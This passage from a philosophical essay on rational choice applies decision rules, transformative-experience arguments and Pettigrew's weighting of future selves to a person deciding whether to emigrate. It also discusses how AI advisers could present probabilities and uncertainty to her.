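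Sobel considered an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, and the adviser would judge each life by standards the person living it never had. The process might also drive the adviser mad, or leave it so used to perfection that it would consider the actual person better off dead.

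Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Railton had suggested approaching full information in steps. It seems fairly clear what Lonnie would want if he learned one more fact, and a long series of such steps might lead to Lonnie-Plus. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which Railton admits is a big "if". If Ana heard first about the friends she would make abroad and then about her father's decline, she might well end up with different wishes than if she heard them in the reverse order.

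The LessWrong post proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament of informed versions of the person, each shaped by a different life, who would vote and trade with one another. No version would need to remember every life, but none could compare them all, and someone would have to decide which versions to include. The post defends the parliament only as a way of estimating what is good for a person. Its flaws are easier to accept in an estimate than in a definition, which would have to be right in every case.

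Rosati also objected that the informed self may be too different from the actual person to speak for them. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates them. If Ana wants to become more adventurous, an adventurous informed self isn't too different from her to advise her. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Rosati conceded that the informed self could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person seek a better view.

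Shemmer's own objection seems harder to answer. The informed self has to adjust its wishes to suit the actual person, but Railton does not explain what standard it should use. Requiring it to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer suggests that, at a minimum, someone the actual person has good reason to trust should be able to see, at least in principle, why the advice is justified. Otherwise the advice is imposed on the person. An AI adviser could meet a similar condition by giving reasons that Ana or someone she trusts can check.

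A decision aid also can't consult the informed self, so it has to guess what that self would want. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. An observer might predict that an informed David would want him to go. If the observer predicts this because David already loves music, the prediction rests on his present desires. If the observer predicts it because informed David would have become a music lover, the actual David may feel nothing for music and gain nothing by going.

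### Settling for adequate information

These difficulties might suggest that looking beyond actual preferences was a mistake. The philosopher David Enoch compared the informed self to a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to match. But if a person's desires determine what is good for them, better-informed desires have nothing further to match, so it is unclear why improving them should matter.

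Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the tester has them clear their palate between flavours so that they react to the ice cream and not to their toothpaste. This precaution does not presuppose that there is a correct favourite.

Sobel's reply justifies correcting Ana's beliefs about the options without requiring that she know everything. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) takes this more modest position. It gives up fully informed preferences as untenable and defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. How much information they need can vary with the person and the choice.

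The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer one way to apply this, which Fumagalli defends. They treat one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When choices conflict, they don't rank the options unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake, such as misunderstanding what an option involves. If Ana's March choice to move rested on misreading the salary, the aid can discard it and keep her June choice to stay. If she understood the offer both times, their method does not rank the options.

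This is a reasonable standard for an adviser. It requires correcting errors, giving Ana time and asking her again, all of which are feasible. But an adviser can meet it without knowing how likely the move is to succeed. A fully informed adviser would know how the move would turn out and could recommend it if it would go well. Ana's adviser has to work with probabilities, and the evidence may not support a definite one.

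### When the probability is unknown

If p is the chance that the move goes well, then

EU(move) = 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

which equals the 50 for staying at the 4/9 found earlier. Suppose Ana can say only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving is then worth anything from 37 to 73, and expected utility gives no verdict. Decision theorists describe her as having imprecise probabilities, which they represent by a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

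She could take the middle of the range, 0.5, which gives moving 55, as before. A defender of precise probabilities would recommend this, since she has to choose somehow and has no evidence favouring either end of the range. But it treats an unfamiliar job market like a fair coin, and Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people reasonably distinguish between known and unknown probabilities. Given one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 in an unknown mixture, many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences, because red and black can't both be less likely than a half.

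Other decision rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced into decision theory, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Under minimax regret, proposed by Leonard Savage, they pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means the gap between what they get and the most they could have got if they had known how things would turn out.

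| | Value if the move would go well | Value if it would go badly | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Stay | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under maximin Ana should stay, because her worst outcome is 50 if she stays and 10 if she moves. Under minimax regret she should move, because moving could leave her at most 40 worse off than staying, while staying could leave her 50 worse off than moving.

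Maximin ranks options only by their worst case, so it would still favour staying if a successful move were worth a million, or if a failed one were worth 49. John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suits situations where probabilities are very uncertain, the person cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. Ana meets the first condition, but the 100 she gave a successful move suggests she cares about the gains.

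Minimax regret takes gains into account, but it depends on how far apart the utilities are, whereas maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes. Although minimax regret appears to do without probabilities, it gives the same advice as assuming a one-half probability of success when there are two options and one has a certain outcome. For Ana, moving has the smaller maximum regret whenever staying is worth less than 55, the midpoint between 10 and 100, which is also the expected utility of moving if success and failure are equally likely.

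Minimax regret can also switch its recommendation from one option to another when someone adds a third, even if it doesn't recommend the third. Suppose Ana could join a rival firm at home, which would be worth 70 to her if the firm abroad did badly and 20 if it did well. If the firm abroad did badly, moving would now leave her 60 short of the best available result. The largest regrets become 60 for moving, 50 for staying and 80 for joining the rival, so the recommendation switches from moving to staying. Designers of an aid that uses this rule therefore have to choose carefully which options it lists.

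Neither rule uses what Ana does know about the probability. If she applies the same ideas to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected utility of moving is 37, so the cautious choice is still to stay. Measured in expected utility, moving could turn out to be the worse choice by up to 13, and staying by up to 23, so a person minimising regret would still move. She could also mix the two ends, giving the upper end a weight w:

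37(1 − w) + 73w

Moving beats staying when w is above 13/36, or about 0.36. But w then measures how optimistic she is willing to be, and evidence about the job cannot determine it.

The aid should probably not choose a rule for her without telling her. It can explain that moving is better if her chance of success is above 44%, then look for evidence that would show clearly whether her chance is above or below that. If the range still includes 44%, the remaining disagreement is about how much risk she should accept. She may then have a reason to wait and learn more, if the offer allows it.

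### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far Ana knows what could happen, even if she can't say how likely it is. Now suppose it has never occurred to her that the host country might change its visa rules and make her leave, after she has lost the right to return home. Probability theory normally has people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(outcome given evidence) = P(evidence given outcome) × P(outcome) / P(evidence)

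To use the rule, Ana must already have a probability for the outcome, but she has none for expulsion because she has never thought of it. A probability of zero would instead mean that she had considered expulsion and ruled it out. Starting from zero wouldn't help either, because the rule would keep the probability at zero whatever evidence arrived.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for what should happen when a person becomes aware of something new. Ordinary updating rules out some possibilities and scales up the rest, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Karni and Vierø's rule, called reverse Bayesianism, makes room for new possibilities by scaling down the old ones, again keeping their relative probabilities the same. If Ana gives expulsion a probability of 0.2, success and failure drop from 0.5 each to 0.4 each. If expulsion is worth 0 to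 her, then

EU(move) = 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 44

and she should stay. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't tell her how likely expulsion is, though. The advice changes once she puts it above 1/11, or about 9%, and she has to get that number from somewhere else.

The old ratio also probably shouldn't always stay the same. Perhaps Ana thought of expulsion because a colleague told her how foreigners are treated there. The same story might be evidence that an ordinary failure is more likely relative to success. A defender can reply that she should first add the new outcome and then update on the evidence. In practice these steps may be hard to separate, because what brings an outcome to mind is often evidence about the others.

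*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) examines how people can plan for outcomes they haven't thought of. People can't choose what they are unaware of, and each discovery surprises them, but they learn to recognise situations in which surprises are common. For example, Ana has lived in her home town all her life, so she can reasonably expect more surprises abroad than at home, even without knowing what they will be.

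She can represent this with a catch-all entry on her list, "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.2 if she moves and keeps success and failure equally likely. If surprises abroad would be worth v to her on average, moving is worth

0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × v = 44 + 0.2v

and beats staying when v is above 30, ignoring surprises at home. To judge how large the entry should be, she could read accounts by people who emigrated and count how often something they hadn't foreseen decided how things went. The accounts would also give her some idea whether the surprises were mostly good or bad, although emigrants to other countries may have faced different ones.

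An unnamed outcome is harder to manage than a named one, even with the catch-all. Ana can ask a lawyer about visa rules only once she has thought of them. She can prepare for outcomes she hasn't thought of by keeping some savings and staying on good terms with her old employer, since both would help in many emergencies.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people often can't compare options at all when unforeseen consequences matter this much. The argument concerns altruists trying to improve the world as a whole, who have far more consequences to consider than Ana does. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* offers a more hopeful model, in which people have the relevant facts but haven't had time to work out everything that follows from them. A chess engine, for example, has all the rules but cannot follow every line of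 play. In this model, enough deliberation can make the chance of missing something important arbitrarily small. Some of Ana's oversights are probably of this kind, but if no government has yet considered changing the visa rules, she can't learn that one will by thinking longer about the information she has now.

### What an AI adviser can add

An AI adviser can point out things Ana hasn't thought of. Villiger gives the example of choosing a restaurant in a new city. AI can list the places within a ten-minute walk, warn that shellfish might cause an allergic reaction, find studies that put the risk at roughly 3%, and find descriptions of what such a reaction is like. It could do the same for Ana with employers and visa rules, and it might suggest working from home, the option missing from her original list.

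AI can also propose options that nobody had identified before, as it now does in drug development. Villiger notes that researchers still have to test the proposed drugs in a laboratory because they may not work as predicted. Ana would likewise have to check with her employer that a suggested arrangement was available. She also can't easily tell when to stop asking for more options. To know whether another search is worthwhile, she would have to estimate how good the options she hasn't found are likely to be.

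Forecasts are useful when there are enough similar cases to learn from. For example, AI systems use large records of earlier convictions to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Ana's prospects depend on which earlier emigrants she most resembles. Suppose that 60% of people in her profession are satisfied with a move abroad, but only 35% of those who go alone. The first figure would give her a reason to move, but the second would give her a reason to stay. A model that combined both factors might be better, but only if the records include enough people like her.

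Villiger assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from the data it has, and that users can roughly judge how accurate those conclusions are. The second assumption can easily fail in conversation. If Ana asks a chatbot for her chance of success and it answers 48%, moving appears to be worth 53.2, and the question looks settled. If the evidence supports only a range from 30% to 70%, she can't tell from that answer that the evidence doesn't favour either choice. A better answer would include the range, the cases it came from, the 44% threshold at which the advice changes, and what the estimate leaves out.

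An AI adviser can be just as overconfident about Ana's values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models an AI assistant that learns a person's utilities from their choices and then either acts or leaves the decision to them. The paper proves that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will reliably leave decisions to them only if it represents its uncertainty about their utilities instead of relying on a single best guess.

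To see why, suppose the assistant is sure that moving is worth 55 to Ana and staying is worth 50, and that she picks the worse option one time in five. Leaving the choice to her then yields 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54, less than the 55 the assistant would get by choosing the move for her. Now suppose it thinks staying is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60, and that she knows which. If she makes mistakes at the same rate, leaving the choice to her yields 52 in the first case and 59 in the second, an average of 55.5. The assistant's best guess for staying is still 50, but it now does better by letting her decide.

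## Valuing experiences that will change you

In the last example, Ana knew what staying was worth to her, but the assistant did not. For some outcomes, she may not know either. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people can learn the value of certain experiences only by having them. Her main example is having a first child. If she is right, nobody can give a decision aid a number for the value of such an experience before having it.

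### Paul's argument

Paul describes a childless couple in a position to have a child. As guides for prospective parents suggest, they imagine what having a child would be like for them, compare that with remaining childless, and choose. She argues that neither choice is rational if made this way.

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to estimate the value of each relevant outcome, at least roughly.
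2. For someone choosing in the couple's way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it would be like for them.
3. Some experiences are so unlike anything a person has been through that they can't know what the experience is like until they have it.
4. Having a first child is one of these experiences.
5. So a childless person can't estimate the value of having a child, and can't rationally decide for or against it on this basis.

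The third step comes from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she had no way to value the experience. Paul thinks prospective parents are in Mary's position. They can learn how to change a nappy by looking after a niece, but not what it is like to have a child of their own.

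Paul allows for rough estimates and ordinary mistakes. She claims that prospective parents have nothing on which to base even a rough estimate, so a correct guess would only be luck. Maximin doesn't help, because it still requires values for the outcomes. Listing "wonderful" and "awful" as possible outcomes doesn't help either, since the couple would have to know how wonderful and how awful.

A decision aid would still get a number from Ana. Without any idea of what living abroad is like, she could have told the analyst that she would be indifferent at a four in nine chance of success. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that Paul's objection applies only if utilities are real strengths of desire that people consult when they deliberate. An economist who treats utilities as a summary of preferences can accept Ana's answer as it stands. But Ana wants to know whether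 her answer is a good one, and she can't learn that from a summary of her preferences.

### Two kinds of transformation

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, for instance by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. People can also foresee some changes in their values quite well. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who is considering joining the police and knows that officers often come to value conformity more.

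These create different problems for a decision aid. With Vegemite, the aid has no value to enter. Aneri's choice has two possible values, one based on her present values and one on those she would have as an officer, and the aid needs a rule for how much each should count. Parenthood often creates both problems. Emigration may too, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists moving to a new country as a transformative experience.

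### What people can know beforehand

Many philosophers reject the fourth step. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like depends on what the person is like and on facts they can find out in advance. New parents lose sleep and money, and most people have some idea of what that feels like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a similar argument that someone who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably expect an unfamiliar yellow grape not to be wildly different.

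Paul replies that becoming a parent is not epistemically transformative for someone who already knows enough about it, perhaps from having helped to raise a much younger sibling. This protects her definition but weakens the claim about parenthood, because research is then needed to establish how many people know enough. A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited in Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That is evidence against a special barrier to predicting how transformative outcomes will feel, though people could be equally bad at both.

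### Asking people who have done it

A person who can't imagine an experience might still learn how much others valued it. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa give the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It still seems rational to look. So a person can have evidence about the value of an experience without knowing what it will be like, and the fifth step of Paul's argument doesn't follow from the others.

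Reports about parenthood are much less uniform. Paul calls parents and childless people lucky if their choice left them better off than the alternative would have, and unlucky if it didn't. Having a child would be a good bet if lucky parents greatly outnumbered unlucky ones and most childless people were unlucky, but the studies available to her in 2015 didn't show that pattern. On many measures, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average than other people, while people who had never had children were about as satisfied as those whose children had grown up. Other results were mixed. In one, fathers were more satisfied but mothers were not.

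Paul objects that relying on such figures means ignoring one's own feelings. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she would have to remain childless if she relied on the average. If the figures were reversed, Anne, who expects to be miserable as a parent, would have to have a child. Paul concludes that people must either ignore what they think parenthood would be like for them or fail to choose rationally.

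This seems too stark. Sally's long-standing wish is evidence, because people who have always wanted children may enjoy parenthood more than people who haven't, and a good study would compare the two groups. Paul answers that research had not yet identified which characteristics matter. That is a reason to gather better data, although she suspects better data would be of limited help.

A harder problem is that parenthood has already changed the people who give these reports. Like the reluctant father in Ullmann-Margalit's example, they may now enjoy a life they would once have disliked. Sally may therefore learn from a contented parent's report how she would feel later, by standards she doesn't hold now.

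### Treating the value as one more uncertainty

Pettigrew has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He argues that expected utility can handle the problem if the decision-maker lists possible values in the same way as possible events. In his simplified example, being a parent might be worth −12, 3 or 10 to him. If 30% of parents report the lowest value, 60% the middle one and 10% the highest, he can use those figures as his own probabilities:

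0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If remaining childless is worth 0, he should not adopt. He only needs to know how likely each value is, not what being a parent is like.

Paul objects that someone who chooses this way is alienated from the decision, because other people's data has replaced their own view of their future. Some evidence suggests that people share this worry. Oktar and Lombrozo gave participants stories in which careful deliberation and intuition favoured different choices, such as a romantic partner who was a better match on paper and one with better rapport. Participants leaned towards intuition when they thought the choice involved authenticity. This shows that people care about authenticity when deciding how to choose, but not that using statistics makes a choice worse.

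Pettigrew's reply is convincing. Someone who consults other parents is gathering evidence about their own utilities, much as they might ask friends with similar tastes about a restaurant. They are still judging for themselves, unlike someone who replaces their own moral opinion with the majority's.

Choosing which parents to consult causes more trouble, as choosing emigrants did for Ana's forecast. If the three shares among adoptive parents were 20%, 65% and 15%, the same sum would give 1.05, and Pettigrew should adopt. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that probabilities can justify a choice only if they amount to knowledge, and that people lack this knowledge if they can't rule out belonging to a relevant group with different figures. Pettigrew replies that this would also count against a doctor who chooses a treatment because it worked in 98% of trial cases, since the patient might belong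 to a group in which it works less often. He is right that the difficulty isn't peculiar to transformative experiences, but the doctor's trial measured the same outcome, a cure, in every patient. Pettigrew's sum requires every parent's figure to be on Pettigrew's own scale, and researchers can't get such figures simply by asking parents for them in a survey.

### Choosing to discover, and aspiring

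In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like. A person deciding whether to try durian, a fruit that some people love and others find revolting, can ask whether they want to find out what it tastes like. The value of finding out doesn't depend on whether they enjoy the fruit. In the same way, a couple deciding whether to have children could ask whether they want to discover what being parents is like and who they would become.

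Pettigrew objects that this proposal ignores the problem. Choosing to discover what parenthood is like leads to the same life as choosing to become a parent, and that life may contain great happiness or misery. A person could just as well consider only the moral value of each option. Paul also argued that the unknown value of living with a child could outweigh every other consideration, and Villiger notes in a survey that nobody has explained why it couldn't outweigh the value of discovery too. The proposal is also of little use when every option is new. If Ana had to choose between emigrating and staying in her country to have a child, she would discover something either way.

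The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often come to value something gradually rather than in a single leap. They work towards a value they only partly grasp, a process she calls aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but they have provisional reasons to take a class and keep practising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard thinks becoming a parent is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because many people spend a long time thinking and learning about it before they decide.

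This is a good description of how many people approach big decisions, and Ana could act on it by learning the language and spending time with people who have emigrated. But Callard explains how it can be rational to pursue a value one already aspires to, not which values to aspire to. Ana might aspire both to an adventurous life abroad and to a settled one near her father. A value she only half grasps may also turn out to be less than she hoped. A wine student who gets bored can drop the class, but Ana would discover her disappointment only after losing the right to return.

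### Translating one person's utilities into another's

An AI system could collect far more testimony than Ana could and find the emigrants who most resemble her. In a 2026 paper, Villiger argues that this would not make a transformative choice rational. His first reason is that the necessary data does not seem to exist.

An AI system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend gives a probability, and 0.3 means the same thing for every prisoner. Utilities are different because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose Tomas, who is much like Ana, has emigrated successfully and values his life abroad at 62. Ana can't work out from that number alone how good the same life would be for her. She could translate it to her own scale if she knew two outcomes, which Villiger calls anchors, that were exactly as good or bad for Tomas as for her.

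| | Tomas's scale | Ana's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Long unemployment at home | 20 | 10 |
| Ordinary life at home | 40 | 50 |
| Successful life abroad | 62 | ? |

If the first two outcomes are anchors, 20 points on Tomas's scale cover the same distance as 40 on Ana's, so

Ana's number = 2 × Tomas's number − 30

and his 62 becomes 94. If a successful move would be worth as much to her as it was to him, moving would be worth 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 10 = 52, slightly more than staying. Now suppose that ordinary life at home is the only anchor. She would know that Tomas's 40 matches her 50, but not how large his units are. If one of his points equalled one of hers, his 62 would become 72, moving would be worth only 41, and she should stay.

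It is hard to show that any outcome really is an anchor. Tomas's numbers only reflect how he compares his own outcomes, so we can't tell from them whether unemployment is as bad for him as it is for Ana. One suggestion is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Pettigrew's counterexample is Michael, who keeps imagining worse things that could happen. Each new horror becomes his 0 and moves every outcome below his best up the scale, so a lemon ice cream seems to become more valuable to him just because he has thought of a new form of torture.

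Pettigrew thinks people can do better when comparing their own earlier and later selves. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that her liking for police work has grown by as much as the difference she used to feel between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Two such judgements would put her old and new utilities on the same scale. But she needs some insight into both selves to make these judgements, and Ana doesn't yet have that insight into the person she would become abroad.

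An adviser could partly avoid the anchor problem by asking Tomas about gambles. On his numbers, ordinary life at home is as good as a gamble with a 48% chance of a successful life abroad and a 52% chance of long unemployment. Those percentages would be the same whatever zero and unit he used. If Ana would feel the same way about the gamble once she had lived abroad, her value for a successful move must be about 94, and the adviser doesn't need to show that unemployment is equally bad for both of them. The adviser still has to assume that her preferences would come to resemble his. So the anchor problem looks less fundamental than Villiger suggests, and much of what remains is finding the right people to compare her with.

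### Ratings, and what AI can add

Villiger also considers simpler data: emigrants could rate their lives abroad on a seven-point scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". He accepts that, given enough ratings and profiles, AI could make a clear prediction of how much someone like Ana would like living there. But he questions what the prediction would mean, because the steps between ratings may not be equal, other people may understand the words differently, and how much a person likes an outcome is only part of its value.

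Unequal steps between ratings can change the advice. Suppose Ana's predicted rating is 7 if the move succeeds and 2 if it fails, and she rates staying at 5. If success and failure are equally likely, moving averages 4.5 and she should stay. But if the top rating, 7, covers lives so good that it should count as 9, moving averages 5.5. Ratings are more useful when the risks are small or most answers fall on one side. If nearly everyone like Ana extremely disliked living abroad, she would have a good reason to stay even without an exact scale.

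Another possibility is to predict Ana's choice from what similar people chose, as Netflix does with films, without estimating her values. Villiger argues that this is pointless here, because those people didn't know which option was better for them either. He is more interested in systems that also use a person's own emails, posts and viewing habits. These data might show that someone watches a lot of baby videos. But predicting from this that they would enjoy being a parent requires a general rule that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more, and that rule comes from other people. Villiger sees this as a dilemma, because the prediction can use other people's values for the transformative outcome or the person's own values for something else, but not the person's own values for the outcome itself.

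This is true, but Pettigrew's reply to Paul applies here too. A prediction doesn't have to come from Ana's own values to be evidence about them. Villiger anticipates this and argues that even if the predictions were accurate, the person would still be alienated from the self they would become. One proposed remedy is a digital twin, a language model trained on someone's personal data and altered to simulate the effects of the experience. The person could then talk to a version of themselves who had become a parent. Villiger doubts that this would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like them, since the twin has never had a child. The effects of parenthood also depend on the particular child, which the twin has no information about.

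Villiger concludes that AI assistance does not make transformative choices rational. How far this follows depends on the earlier replies. If a rational choice requires a person to imagine what living with the outcome would be like, as Paul holds, AI can't make that possible. If evidence about the outcome's value is enough, AI can help by finding more of it and matching it more closely to the person. Villiger argued in 2023 that reflecting on past and present desires while consulting testimony could make such a choice both rational and authentic. An AI adviser could presumably help with both the reflection and the testimony.

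His last argument applies even if every forecast is right. Suppose an AI adviser correctly told Ana that moving is better by her present values but staying is better by the values she would have after some years abroad. She would still have to decide how much weight to give each set of values. Villiger considers this a normative question that can't be settled by prediction.

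## Weighing the preferences of earlier and later selves

Suppose Ana now knows how life abroad would turn out, so no outcome is uncertain. She also knows that living there would change what she values. Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values do shift towards those of the society they join, because their whole social environment has changed. Ana's numbers now differ from before, and for the moment we assume that both columns use the same scale.

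| | Value to Ana now | Value to Ana later, if she has made this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 40 | 90 |
| Stay | 60 | 55 |

Her present values favour staying. But moving would give her a life worth 90 to the person living it, and staying one worth only 55. Behavioural welfare economists have a similar problem because they commonly model a person as several selves. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) ask which of those selves has authority.

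### Following a single set of preferences

The simplest rule is to follow present preferences, under which Ana stays. A defender can add that this doesn't neglect her later self, because her 60 and her 40 already include any concern she has for that self. Pettigrew accepts this if utilities only summarise preferences. But he takes them to be real strengths of desire, and how strongly Ana now wants to live abroad is separate from how much her later desires should count. He gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety if he pays £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then. If only his present taste for rollercoasters counted, he should pay, which seems absurd.

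Ana could instead follow the preferences she will have later. One difficulty is that her choice determines what those will be. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. Whichever she did, she would love the child she had and wouldn't exchange it for any other, so she would be equally glad of either choice. Her later approval therefore gives her no reason to conceive now, and following only her later preferences leaves out her present preference for a healthy child, which is a good reason to wait.

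Another approach denies that basic values change. Erik wants physical pleasure at every age, and only the things that give it to him change, much as Stigler and Becker said of heroin users. On this view, a person should ask how far each moment of a life would satisfy whoever is living it, then add up the results. Pettigrew thinks this is right for Erik but wrong in general. His counterexample is Chinara, who while writing a novel would badly want to have finished it, but would stop caring once it was done. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so by this rule the project is worthless. Yet working towards something one wants hardly seems irrational. The rule also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Ana would have to move even if the later satisfaction were only slightly greater, however much she now disliked the person she would become.

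Ana might also ask which preferences she would prefer to have. This works for Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Pettigrew agrees that Giang has a reason to spend time with a friend who would have that effect on him. But higher-order preferences can change too. Ana may now be glad that she puts home first, and after some years abroad she may be just as glad that she no longer does. If she asks which of these attitudes she would rather have, the same problem can arise one level up. It is also unclear why the higher-order preference should take priority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

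Pettigrew doubts that these conflicts can be handled by treating a person's values as beliefs about one correct set of utilities. New parents sometimes talk about their values this way, saying that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. On this view, Ana could treat her later self's values as evidence and revise her opinion of life abroad as far as she trusted her later self's judgment. Pettigrew accepts that some outcomes are objectively better than others, but this approach also requires a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and exactly how much better, which he finds implausible.

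### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew compares a person to an organisation whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self is like a chief executive who holds the post for a while and makes decisions on behalf of all the members. He proposes that this self should average the members' utilities:

U(outcome) = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that the past, present and future selves give to the outcome. The weights a₁ to aₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Only selves who exist in an outcome count towards its value, so the utility of the Ana who has moved counts towards the value of moving but not of staying. If the outcomes are uncertain, the person calculates expected utility as usual, using these averages.

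The probabilities come from the present self alone. At every time, Ana is trying to get the facts right, so she can treat what her other selves believe as evidence and then rely on her own updated view. Her utilities at different times have no such common aim, so if she took note of her later self's values but decided by her own, that self could fairly complain of being ignored.

Suppose present Ana has weight a and her later self has the rest. Then

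move = 40a + 90(1 − a) = 90 − 50a

stay = 60a + 55(1 − a) = 55 + 5a

and moving wins when a is below 7/11, or about 64%. With equal weights, moving scores 65 and staying 57.5. Ana can therefore rationally choose a life she doesn't now want.

The weights can also differ between outcomes. Staying is worth between 55 and 60 however Ana weighs the selves who would experience it. Moving is therefore better if her present self has less than 60% of the weight in valuing the move, and worse if it has more than 70%. Between 60% and 70%, the answer depends on the weights she uses for staying.

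Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from the members' views than necessary. He proves that, given his conditions on how to measure distance, for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every member's view. For instance, a value of 95 for the move would be further from both of Ana's figures than a value of 90.

He also acknowledges that the rule's advice can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. His remedy is to describe them in enough detail that no past, present or future self would care about any further detail. This would be hard for Ana, because she would have to include things that only her later self will care about, some of which may not have occurred to her yet.

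### Putting the selves on one scale

The calculation assumed that Ana's present and later numbers share a scale. Economists who average the utilities of a fixed group of people need only a common unit, because adding 10 to all of one person's numbers raises every policy's average equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ana's scales also need a common zero, because the self who has moved exists only if she moves. Adding 10 to all of that self's numbers doesn't change her preferences, but it raises the later value of moving by 10, to 100, and leaves the value of staying unchanged. Moving would then win up to a present weight of 9/13, about 69%. Subtracting 20 instead would lower the threshold to 3/7, about 43%.

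Pettigrew explains why finding something Ana likes exactly as much as before, such as chocolate ice cream, isn't enough to put her earlier and later utilities on the same scale. Utilities apply to whole outcomes, and for the later Ana an outcome with ice cream in it also includes living abroad, which she has come to value more. At most, the difference ice cream makes has stayed the same, which gives a common unit but no common zero. He relies instead on comparisons like Aneri's in the last section, which Ana can't make yet.

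The economist John Harsanyi suggested making comparisons by imagining oneself as other people and asking, for example, whether it would be better to be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that preferences of this kind make sense but aren't a promising basis for comparing different people's well-being. Pettigrew worries about using them to compare one person's selves because people facing transformative choices often can't imagine their later selves accurately. Ana's aid should probably treat her 90 as a range. If the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 100, the advice stays the same across that range only when the weight on her present self is below 43% or above 69%.

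### What sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places almost no constraints on the weights. He suggests considerations a person might use to set them, drawing mainly on Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that being strictly the same person often matters less than how far the earlier and later selves share such things as memories, beliefs and values. On this view, Ana may reasonably give less weight to herself in forty years than to herself next year.

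Giving less weight to more distant selves does little to protect her present values unless the weights fall steeply. Suppose that her values change within a year of the choice, and that she gives each year's self a fixed fraction of the previous year's weight. Over a long life, her present self has 7/11 of the total only if that fraction is about 4/11. Next year's self would then count for little more than a third as much as her present self, and the following year's for about an eighth. Few people care so little about their near future. But if every year counts equally, decades of later selves outweigh her present one. Pettigrew thinks a person could feel alienated from a decision made that way, and he concludes that rationality doesn't require equal weights.

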